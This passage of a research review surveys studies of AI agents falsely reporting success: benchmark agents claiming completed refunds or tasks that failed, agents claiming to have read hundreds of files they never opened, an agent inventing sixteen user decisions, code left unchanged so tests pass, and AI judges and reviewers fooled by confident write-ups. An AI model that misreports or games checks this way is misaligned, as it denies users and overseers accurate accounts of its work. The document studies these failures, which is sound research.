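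The best evidence that false approvals did not take over is the marking done by experts outside the loop. They found that the final model's highest-scoring proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. On problems it had not fully solved, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. These proofs came from a search with 64 initial candidates per problem and 64 analyses of each, so the results do not show how reliable a single self-score is.

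### Honest reports that earn nothing

Training that ignores a model's self-reports does not necessarily keep them honest. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that admitted 68% of its failures on the Countdown number puzzle and trained it with GRPO in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The average admission rate was 63%, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate. Training did not consistently suppress admissions, but how often a model admitted failure afterward depended largely on chance.

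Very small differences changed the outcome. When Feng and colleagues altered only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. In the most variable of eight tests, ten continuations from the same half-trained model ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. When the model didn't admit a failure, it sometimes just stopped without claiming success. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of its failures, depending on the run, and a larger model with 7 billion parameters did so in 2% to 59%.

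These results are as much evidence against a dependable false loop as against dependable honesty, because neither recurred from run to run. A test with a neutral phrase suggests why. Models that had learned to write "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it wrote it between 0% and 90% of the time after further training. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviour varies most when training does little to specify it.

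Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts made admissions much more consistent. It also lowered the solve rate in the small models and raised it slightly in the larger one. The penalty preserves whatever reporting habits the model began with, and it applies only to failures, so the training program needs a way to identify failed attempts.

### Where the truth comes from

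The other methods also depend on ground truth. Calibration rewards need a correct answer for every training question, and DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to score proofs and analyses before it could do without them. If the source of truth is wrong, a scoring rule teaches the model to predict the errors too. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time, and an automatic checker passes every right answer and one in five wrong answers, the checker approves 76% of the answers. The model then scores best by stating a confidence of 0.76, and it would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who used the same checker.

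A model's own judgement is a weak safeguard against such errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether two large models could distinguish their own wrongly approved answers from correctly approved ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an AUROC of 0.617 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.639, both only moderately better than guessing. They did better on a much smaller model's wrongly approved answers (0.894 and 0.786), but those were different answers, so the gap does not measure how lenient the models are towards their own work.

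Confession training comes closest to working without ground truth, since the judge has no labels showing whether the model complied. But the judge still has to assess the evidence in the confession. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. In the experiment with the weak judge, OpenAI could tell that the confessions were becoming more accurate only because it could compare them with a stronger evaluator's judgments. That comparison would be impossible for work that no available evaluator can judge.

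## Tests of whether models report their own failures

Researchers can also test finished models without training them further. A model does a task and reports how it went, and the researchers compare its report with an independent record of the work. Many of the models in these tests are commercial products, probably far larger than those in the training experiments.

### The same action in two places

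Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias, a model's leniency towards actions that appear to be its own, by changing where the same action appeared in a conversation. In the baseline, a user presents an action, such as a code patch, in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it out of ten. In a second version, the patch appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for the rating. In a third, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

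The clearest results come from code, because running it shows whether it works. Khullar and colleagues took problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests for each, and kept those that a weaker model had failed to solve. Models wrote patches for these problems and rated them. In a fresh conversation, the ratings put a working patch and a faulty one in the wrong order about 1% of the time (AUROC 0.99). This rose to about 8% when the patch appeared in an earlier turn (AUROC 0.92) and 11% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply (AUROC 0.89).

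The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working patches, so most of the extra leniency went to work that didn't deserve it. The lost accuracy can't be due to a lack of skill, since the fresh conversation used the model's own patches too. (The figures come from one pairing of models and not from all ten. The paper's text and the caption of its figure disagree about whether the model rating its own code was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.)

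When the patch stayed in the user's turn and only its stated author changed, a model's average rating typically changed by no more than half a point. The AUROC also stayed at 0.99 when a patch written by another model was placed in the judging model's own turn. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples would therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99, but then use a monitor that scores 0.89 on its own work.

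In some cases, models rated their own actions so much more leniently that the difference would have reversed a decision. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, and in one setting the models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when it had leaked the document itself earlier. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting models reason longer before answering had no consistent effect.

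The bias reversed in seven of the ten models when they rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written. On average, these models were harsher towards essays presented as their own, by up to 2.4 points. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in a current agent after hours of work is unknown. They propose copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse what the model has already processed.

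### Preference for one's own style

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. Experiments on self-preference compare different texts, whereas Khullar and colleagues compared the same text in different places. In Khullar and colleagues' account of earlier research, Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to its preference for that writing. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, because a language model gives higher scores to text that is predictable to it, including its own. Later work found that models also favour the output of related models.

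Self-preference can be harmless. A stronger model may choose its own answers because they are better, and two developers may have trained their models to value different things. Self-preference becomes a problem when the model's answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that it causes a disproportionate share of bad verdicts in those cases.

Self-attribution bias and self-preference need different remedies. Starting a new conversation removes the sign that the judge wrote the patch, but the patch keeps its style and whatever else makes the text familiar to the judge. A judge model from another developer is therefore a better remedy for self-preference. In a self-confirming loop, self-attribution bias matters most when an agent reviews its work in the same conversation where it did the work, and self-preference matters most when a second copy of the model reviews it.

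### False success in customer service

Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings, while other tests look at what agents report unprompted when they finish. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in the published records of two benchmarks. A false success is a claim of completion that the recorded state of the environment contradicts, such as a message that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

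The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state of the environment with the one the task requires. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 of which failed. He counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and no phrase such as "I'm unable to". By this measure, 616 failures (36%) were false successes and 753 (44%) were honestly reported. The remaining 361 had both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

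The label is fairly broad. It would cover an agent that should have cancelled two bookings, cancelled only one, and closed with "successfully cancelled". That statement is true of one booking, but the customer would still think the matter was settled.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies. Advani found that when it falsely claimed success, this reasoning explained why the action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

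The domain mattered even more. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in the shop domain, but only 3% in the telecoms domain, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests that agents may claim success less often when someone else can check, but offers this only as a hypothesis, because the telecoms domain is the only one in the benchmark with such a customer and differs from the other two in other ways.

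### Agents that record their own status

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. When an agent finishes, it enters "success" or "fail" in a database, so there is no need to interpret phrases. A separate program checks whether the apps are in the right state. Advani used records from four models, all from 2024 or earlier, running in four set-ups.

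Agents in two of the set-ups entered "success" 2,602 times and never entered "fail". Advani left them out because a status that never varies can't be used to judge the work. Of all the agents tested, these come closest to the agent that writes "done" with probability 1 whatever has happened. The cause is probably the software around the model rather than the model itself, since agents in the other two set-ups sometimes recorded a failure.

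In those other two set-ups, 1,879 failed runs ended with an explicit status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the status was "success". The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, and fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely recorded success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that recorded a failure, so many of the false successes probably came from stopping too early.

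The kind of task also mattered. On Spotify tasks, 94.5% of failures had a "success" status, compared with 65.2% on Amazon tasks. Advani attributes this to Amazon tasks requiring a concrete step, such as placing an order, and a missing order is hard to overlook. Spotify tasks mostly involve looking things up. In the typical false success, the agent read a lot of information, changed nothing and declared the task complete.

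### Claims to have read every file

An agent may also misreport what it did, whether or not the result is good. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve recent models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The eight commercial models included Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, each run in its developer's own software. The tasks contained between 100 and 519 files to review, and all of them together fitted within the amount of text each commercial model can handle at once. Nothing in the tasks was broken or impossible. The prompt asked the agent to report what its review had covered.

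The record of the agent's tool use shows which files it opened. Smyth and colleagues set a low bar: a file counted as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, the agent left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. That is incomplete work and not yet a false report. The reports on these 774 runs fell into three groups:

- 409 (52.8%) falsely claimed a complete review.
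- 213 (27.5%) did not mention the gap.
- 152 (19.6%) admitted it.

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but left out that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named a large group of unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

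Smyth and colleagues call both false claims and silence "misleading", which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading. Rates for individual models range from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The 52.8% figure, which counts only false claims, is the better measure of false all-clear reports, because silence about a gap is not a statement that all is well. The two measures differ greatly for some models, such as Grok-4.6, which misled in 76% of its incomplete runs by the wider definition but made an outright false claim in only 10%.

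A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into these groups. Its task was easier than most judges' because it received a list of the files the agent had and had not read. When Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer all eight times for 91% of the runs.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. A false claim is therefore not a sign of especially poor work, but it does remove the user's reason to look further.

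Some false assurances came from models that had read the material. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one defective proof to sign off, the models that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. They also wrote that every step had a justification, although one step, the faulty one, had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the proof it was given. If so, the false report was an honest mistake, and the same model might well repeat it on a second reading.

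### Passing work to other agents

Several of these products let an agent hand parts of a job to "subagents", copies of itself that report back to it. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the use of subagents in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 without subagents to 195 with them, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

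The two changes have opposite effects on the number of misleading reports. Multiplying them gives about 276 such reports without subagents and 183 with them, so users would have met fewer. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the report almost never included a warning, possibly because the main agent knows about much of the work only from its subagents' accounts. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. One copy of the model can then give a false all-clear based on another copy's.

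The percentages in this study come from demanding reviews and may not apply to all work by agents. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and spread the evidence across them because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have affected how that model compares with the others.

### Robots that stop too soon

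*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents running newer models, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The agents controlled robot arms in 30 physical tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi, screwing in a light bulb and folding a T-shirt. Most of the work took place in simulation, where a program could determine from the objects' movements whether the agent had succeeded. The agent never saw this result, and reaching the goal did not end the attempt, so it had to decide for itself when to declare the task complete.

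Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. Bai and colleagues then looked at whether the agents could have recognised these failures. For 23 of the tasks, they gave a fresh judge only the last camera images the agent received before its claim. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a new conversation.

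This resembles what Khullar and colleagues found with code, but the cause may be different. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims that way. The agents may have assumed that a movement had worked, in which case the fresh judge did better because it was asked to look. The value of the judge's verdicts also depends on how often it would reject true claims, since a judge that rejected everything would catch every false one.

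Bai and colleagues tried a remedy that checked each grasp and placement and told the agent when one had failed. The number of false claims hardly changed. Each version had only 60 attempts. Without the remedy, 14 of 16 failed attempts ended in a false claim (87.5%), compared with 13 of 16 with it (81.2%) and 15 of 20 when the system also retried the failed action automatically (75.0%). In the last version, the share fell only because there were more failures. The remedy checked individual movements, and a robot can complete all of them without having done what the user wanted.

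### How much a claim of success is worth

The figures so far mostly start from the failures and ask how many came with a good report. A user is in the opposite position. The user has a good report and wants to know how likely it is to be false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Both shares can be worked out, at least roughly, for each test:

| Test | Failures followed by a false all-clear | All-clear reports that were false |
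|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 36% | at least 7% |
| AppWorld (two set-ups) | 76% | 71% |
| Review tasks, explicit claims only | 53% | at least 53% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Code | 82% | 26% |
| Robot tasks, Codex | 71% | 22% |

The two "at least" figures are calculated as if every successful run also ended in an all-clear report. If some did not, a larger share of the failed runs ended in false all-clear reports. For the review tasks, a failure means an incomplete review.

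On the robot tasks, Claude Code came close to the example agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks and reports "done" on all of them. It failed about 30% of its attempts and claimed completion in nearly 95%. A user who knew this record would estimate a 70% chance of success before reading the report and a 74% chance after reading a claim of completion. In the rare cases where the agent did not claim completion, it had almost certainly failed, so a user learned far more from an admission of failure than from a claim of completion.

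Claims of success were more informative in customer service. About 82% of all runs succeeded, compared with up to 93% of those where the agent clearly claimed success, because the agents admitted a good part of their failures. A developer who wants informative reports therefore has to get agents to admit more of their failures, because improving the work alone does not make the reports more informative.

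Bai and colleagues compared three ways to control the robot. When Claude Code had to issue one action at a time, it failed 38 of 90 attempts and falsely claimed success in 27 of those failures. When it could write short programs that combined several actions with checks along the way, it failed 22 and falsely claimed success in 19. Users would have seen fewer false reports, but the share of failures that the agent reported as successes rose from 71% to 86%, so the remaining failures were harder to find from the reports.

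### Language models as judges of false success

The usual way to catch such reports at scale is to have another language model read the record and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 runs from tau2-bench. Each judge worked with five prompts. One included a checklist to go through, and another included only the customer's messages and the tool results, leaving out everything the agent had written.

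No combination separated false successes from true ones well. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was missing. Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 0.63, so a lack of information about the task can't explain the result. A simple program trained on labelled examples to weigh words and word pairs reached about 0.83, so the records did contain usable signs of false success.

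Three of the judges, each from a different developer, scored runs with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem. The same confident message could mislead all of them at once, so a panel of such judges would offer less protection than its size suggests.

Advani reports an even lower best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this does not establish that the judges missed the agents' failures. The judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, in some cases with the task, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its work. All 200 runs were failures, but the agent had recorded "success" in half of them and "fail" in the other half. The AUROC measures how well the judges' scores separated these two halves, so a perfect judge, which would have answered "not completed" every time, would have scored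 0.5. For the same reason, the judges' score cannot fairly be compared with the 0.95 scored by a classifier that Advani trained to tell the two halves apart.

Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, which means it usually rated the falsely reported runs as more complete than the honestly reported ones. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures on tau2-bench, every judge scored between 0.18 and 0.30 under every set of instructions. In 70% to 82% of pairs, the judge gave the worse mark to the agent that admitted its failure, although both had failed.

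Judges do better on some other tasks. A judge working in a fresh conversation reached an AUROC of 0.99 on code patches, and the judge of the robot tasks caught most of the false claims. One likely reason is the kind of evidence they see. A patch is the complete piece of work, and the last camera image shows the state of the table, whereas a customer-service record is a long conversation, much of it the agent's own account. Advani's judges are also older than the models in the robot study, and nobody has repeated the test with current models.

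### Failures that models do report

The low rates of false success in some of these tests are evidence that models don't report success whatever happens. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in about one in eight of its failures. In the telecoms domain, 79% of failures ended with an admission of failure or a handover to a person. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews, without any special training or prompt to do so.

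The type of failure seems to matter as much as the model. In one small, self-published browser test, a model never admitted subtle failures but reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs when its session was killed. With so few runs, the true rate of honest reports after a killed session could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, and one test of one model is weak evidence. But the difference fits the larger studies, in which agents admitted failure more often on Amazon, where an order either exists or does not, than on lookup tasks.

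One explanation is that models report the failures they notice. A lost session presumably interrupts the work, while an agent won't see a misplaced domino unless it looks again. If so, many false all-clear reports result from poor checking. This explanation is less convincing for the review tasks, where the agent's conversation included a record of which files it had opened. An agent that had opened one file out of 240 could tell from that record that it hadn't read the rest. None of these studies examined the models' internal states, so they cannot show whether an agent noticed the failure and left it out of its report.

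### Reports without consequences

Every run in these tests started afresh, and the agent's claim had no effect on its reward, on which outputs a developer kept, or on how closely anyone checked the next task. The tests therefore show that false all-clear reports are common across several kinds of work and many models, but they can't show a self-confirming loop. An agent that claims success in 82% of its failures might do so just as often if every false claim led to closer inspection, or it might stop. Rates may also differ in everyday use, where people respond to reports.

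If a developer used one of Advani's judges to set the reward in training, a false claim of success would usually earn more than an honest admission of failure, which is one part of a self-confirming loop. Nobody trained a model in this study, so it is unknown how much this would suppress admissions.

Something similar may already have happened in the training of the models that Smyth and colleagues tested. They propose two explanations for the models' false claims. One is that graders saw mainly the final report and gave better marks to reports that sounded complete. The other is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never rewarded doing the work differently from claiming to have done it. Only the first explanation involves rewarding false reports. Under the second, models would make false reports without any loop once the work became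 so tedious that claiming to have done it took much less effort than doing it.

OpenAI's experience gives the first explanation some support. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. The three versions of GPT-5.6, which came after that change, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. This does not show that the training failed, because there is no GPT-5.6 model trained without it for comparison. A model may also have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped reading halfway through.

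## Observations of AI agents in everyday use

In everyday use, people act on an agent's reports by merging its code, building on its results or giving it the next job. Records of real work could therefore include the feedback that laboratory tests leave out, but usually nobody has independently verified what the agent achieved.

### A count of overselling in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, more than half from a public collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study counts an agent as "overselling" when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. The agent must also have had access to the information needed for an accurate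 account, such as the output of a test. An overstatement is exempt if the agent names the specific gap in the same message, but not if it corrects itself three messages later.

A case counts as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the conduct was flagrant, such as reporting success after seeing a test fail.

| Source of the sessions | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
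|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The severe cases number about 86 in the public sessions and about four in Transluce's own.

These percentages do not measure how often agents give false all-clear reports. The wider count includes some claims that happened to be true, because an agent that says the tests pass without running them is overselling even if they would have passed. It also omits false claims that the agent could not easily have recognised as false. The severe count is narrower still, because it excludes cases in which the agent had some basis for believing what it said, even though such honest mistakes can also sustain a loop.

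The figures are also shares of all sessions, including those in which the work went well, so they can't be compared with the laboratory rates, most of which are shares of failures.

### AI systems drafted, applied and reviewed the measure

Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, drafted the rubric, the written instructions for judging a session. The model worked from an informal description of overselling, some annotated sessions, and finished rubrics for other behaviours. Transluce's researchers revised the draft where they thought it necessary, ran it on 100 random sessions and read cases flagged as severe. They also compared its verdicts with their own hand labels for a small set of sessions.

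Claude Opus 5 was the judge that applied the rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then reviewed the severe verdicts. It had to make the best case that the agent had not oversold its work before deciding whether the verdict should stand. The researchers went through the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

This procedure guards better against false alarms than against missed cases, as Transluce intended for the severe category. GPT-5.6 Sol was given only sessions already flagged as severe, so it could overturn a verdict but could not find cases the judge had missed. Omissions were especially hard to catch because the judge had to search the whole session to confirm that something was missing. Transluce does not report how often the judge agreed with people.

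The judge also came from the same family as most of the agents. At least 4,578 of the 4,788 public sessions used Claude models. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes research published in 2025 in which model judges gave better scores to systems whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for real differences in performance. If Opus 5 shares blind spots with earlier Claude models, the true rates are higher than the published ones. However, it judged finished sessions from outside, which avoids self-attribution bias.

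### Whose sessions these are

The public sessions come from *SWE-chat*, which automatically adds new sessions from open-source developers' public repositories, so it leaves out companies' private code and developers who don't publish their sessions. A few heavy users can also shape the results. When Transluce separately measured how often agents weakened or bypassed checks on their work, almost half of the severe cases came from one user.

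The gap between 1.8% and 0.1% is too large to be due to chance if the sessions are independent, but its cause is unclear. Transluce's staff may give clearer instructions, set different tasks, use different models or check more closely, but the study did not test any of these explanations.

The study's results also can't be used to rank models. Overselling appeared in 62% of the sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of those with Claude Opus 4.7, but different people used these models for different work. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* points out, only one system answered each prompt in the collection. The samples are also small. The 17% represents eight of 46 sessions, so the true rate for that kind of use could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks, as Transluce recommends.

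### Sixteen questions without an answer

One user started a planning procedure in which the agent was supposed to ask about design decisions and record the answers in a file that other agents would later treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions got blank replies. The agent did not mention this. After each blank reply, it named a specific choice the user had supposedly made, such as keeping both versions of something. It then saved the file and presented a summary of a dozen decisions.

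In the next message, the user asked why there had been no questions and where the answers had come from. The agent admitted that it had made up every decision, and the file was withdrawn. Transluce rates the case as severe because the conduct was flagrant, although it did little damage.

This false report was unusually easy to catch because the user already knew that nobody had asked them anything. The next agent would have had only the file, so it would probably have built what the file described. The product would then have passed a later check against the file.

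### The argument that models seek apparent success

Transluce chose its subject partly because of Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt argues that current models tend towards "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that they act as if they aimed to look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing well. In his experience, they oversell results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He relies mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced.

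Greenblatt sees the problem mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks whose results a program can't easily check. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to rebuild a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model said it had kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask directly whether it had made the change before it said that it hadn't.

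Outright cheating was more common when he left agents to work alone for a long time on very hard problems. On some kinds of task, he saw it in well over half of attempts. He doubts that the models are following a deliberate plan, and suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded them for skipping the parts most likely to fail visibly without saying so. Smyth and colleagues offered a similar explanation, among others, for false claims of complete reviews.

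### AI reviewers who believe the write-up

A separate copy of the model, told not to trust existing descriptions, usually gave Greenblatt a fair picture of simpler work but was less reliable on the hard tasks. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews milder. Some write-ups led a reviewer to believe the agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers who had no such warning missed far more.

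This matters most when a reviewer chooses which work to keep. Greenblatt sometimes had several agents attempt a task in parallel and a reviewer pick the best result. He also found that attempts that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. Suppose each attempt has a one in five chance of involving cheating, and those that do always look best to the reviewer. If the reviewer picks from five attempts, the chance that the winner cheated is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten attempts it is 89%. If the reviewer catches and rejects half of the cheating attempts, the chance with five attempts is still 41%. Greenblatt noticed more cheating when he applied more AI labour to a task, for example by choosing the best of several attempts, but he adds that large tasks may lead to more cheating for other reasons.

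He also suspects that repeated reviews lose their value. Reviewers seemed to judge a project less well when the system running it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to work on. By then the agents had shaped the project to satisfy a reviewer, and the same features could mislead a somewhat different reviewer.

### Whether the models are well aligned or careless

According to Greenblatt, many people, especially employees of AI companies, think that current models genuinely try to do what they should. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on almost every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt replies that developers improve scores on the measures they report. He adds that misbehaviour shows up mainly near the limit of what a model can do, while a fixed set of tasks becomes easier for each new model. He had not used Mythos Preview and calls his view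 of it speculative.

Part of this disagreement is about which kind of work to look at. Greenblatt says he uses models in an unusual way and expects fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. The low rate of severe overselling in the Transluce study fits that expectation. A company whose staff mostly work closely with agents on ordinary programming could honestly conclude that the agents behave well, while Greenblatt could still see constant overselling in week-long research projects.

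Others may accept his observations but put them down to carelessness. A model that overlooks an error message will report success even if it has no drive to look successful. Greenblatt grants that in many of his examples he can't tell poor ability from misalignment, but he notes that models usually admit to unfinished work as soon as he asks, and takes this as a sign that they may have known at some level. However, a direct question also prompts a model to look again, and a careless model might notice the gap only then.

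The pattern of omissions is harder to explain as carelessness. In Greenblatt's account, models mostly skipped the harder parts of a task and parts whose absence was not immediately obvious. They also cited time limits that did not exist. When he required an agent to write that it had completed the whole checklist before it could stop, it sometimes wrote this without finishing the checklist. These are one person's impressions, though, and he did not count cases or compare them with a control.

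Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone, for tasks as demanding for future models as his are for current ones. He thinks it will very likely persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about what good work is.

### Safety research that only looks successful

Research on AI safety is often hard to check. Developers can tell from tests and from what customers buy whether a new model writes better programs, but nobody can directly test in advance whether a method will keep a much more capable future model under control. A convincing but faulty argument for such a method may therefore go unchallenged for longer.

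Greenblatt expects developers to hand most safety research to AI systems, and perhaps soon afterwards to rely on those systems' judgement. The hope is that each generation will help make the next one safer. However, judgements about whether the handover is going well are hard to check. If the AI systems wrongly conclude that a safety method works, their developer may use it to train the next model and give that model more of the research. The false good report would then have influenced the training of the model that assesses the next method.

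He uses the name "Slopolis" for a world in which capable systems produce poor work that looks good. He thinks people there could probably notice, although AI companies would have reasons not to. Commercial pressure should help with the more visible faults, since overselling also hinders research that makes models more capable. Those improvements are less certain to carry over to safety work. For now, he thinks apparent-success-seeking harms safety research only modestly more than other research. His argument is a forecast, and the essay contains no example of a safety result that people relied on and later found to be false for this reason.

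### An index of AI-led research, rated by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, called "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, 26% of the measured work had reached this level, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached full autonomy.

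Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, and Claude also made the ratings behind that figure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and agents did these tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

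If the records include agents' own summaries, a judge that takes them at face value might credit Claude with work that a person had to redo. Equal leniency in both months could hardly explain the whole rise since February, but more persuasive summaries from newer models could explain part of it. The index also measures only who did the work, not how good it was.

However, Anthropic presents the index as a sign of how close AI systems are to building their own successors, so a high value is a reason for caution as well as a mark of success. Even an inflated index would therefore not be a typical false report that all is well.

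METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, and attributed much of the gain to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5 times. METR's estimate therefore gave no sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the speed-up.

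METR did not test the 26% figure, because the speed of progress and the share of work that Claude leads are different quantities. METR also depended on data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

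### How long false reports last

The invented design decisions lasted until the user's next message. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new development machines for Greenblatt. The script printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. That report stood until he tried to use the machines, and he does not say how long that was. The uncompiled code that VentureBeat described went unnoticed for days.

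A mistake by people in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lasted longer. The report cited a staff survey on AI research and counted one missing answer as a negative one. No AI system is known to have made this mistake. Although the report was open to outside scrutiny, the error went about three months without a published correction, until METR (2026) pointed it out in a review published in May. METR also judged that, even without the error, the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk.

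In each of these cases, the problem came to light through the user's memory, a machine that did not work, code that would not compile, or an outside reader, rather than through another status report. The durations probably understate how long false reports can last, because the cases include only reports that have already been exposed.

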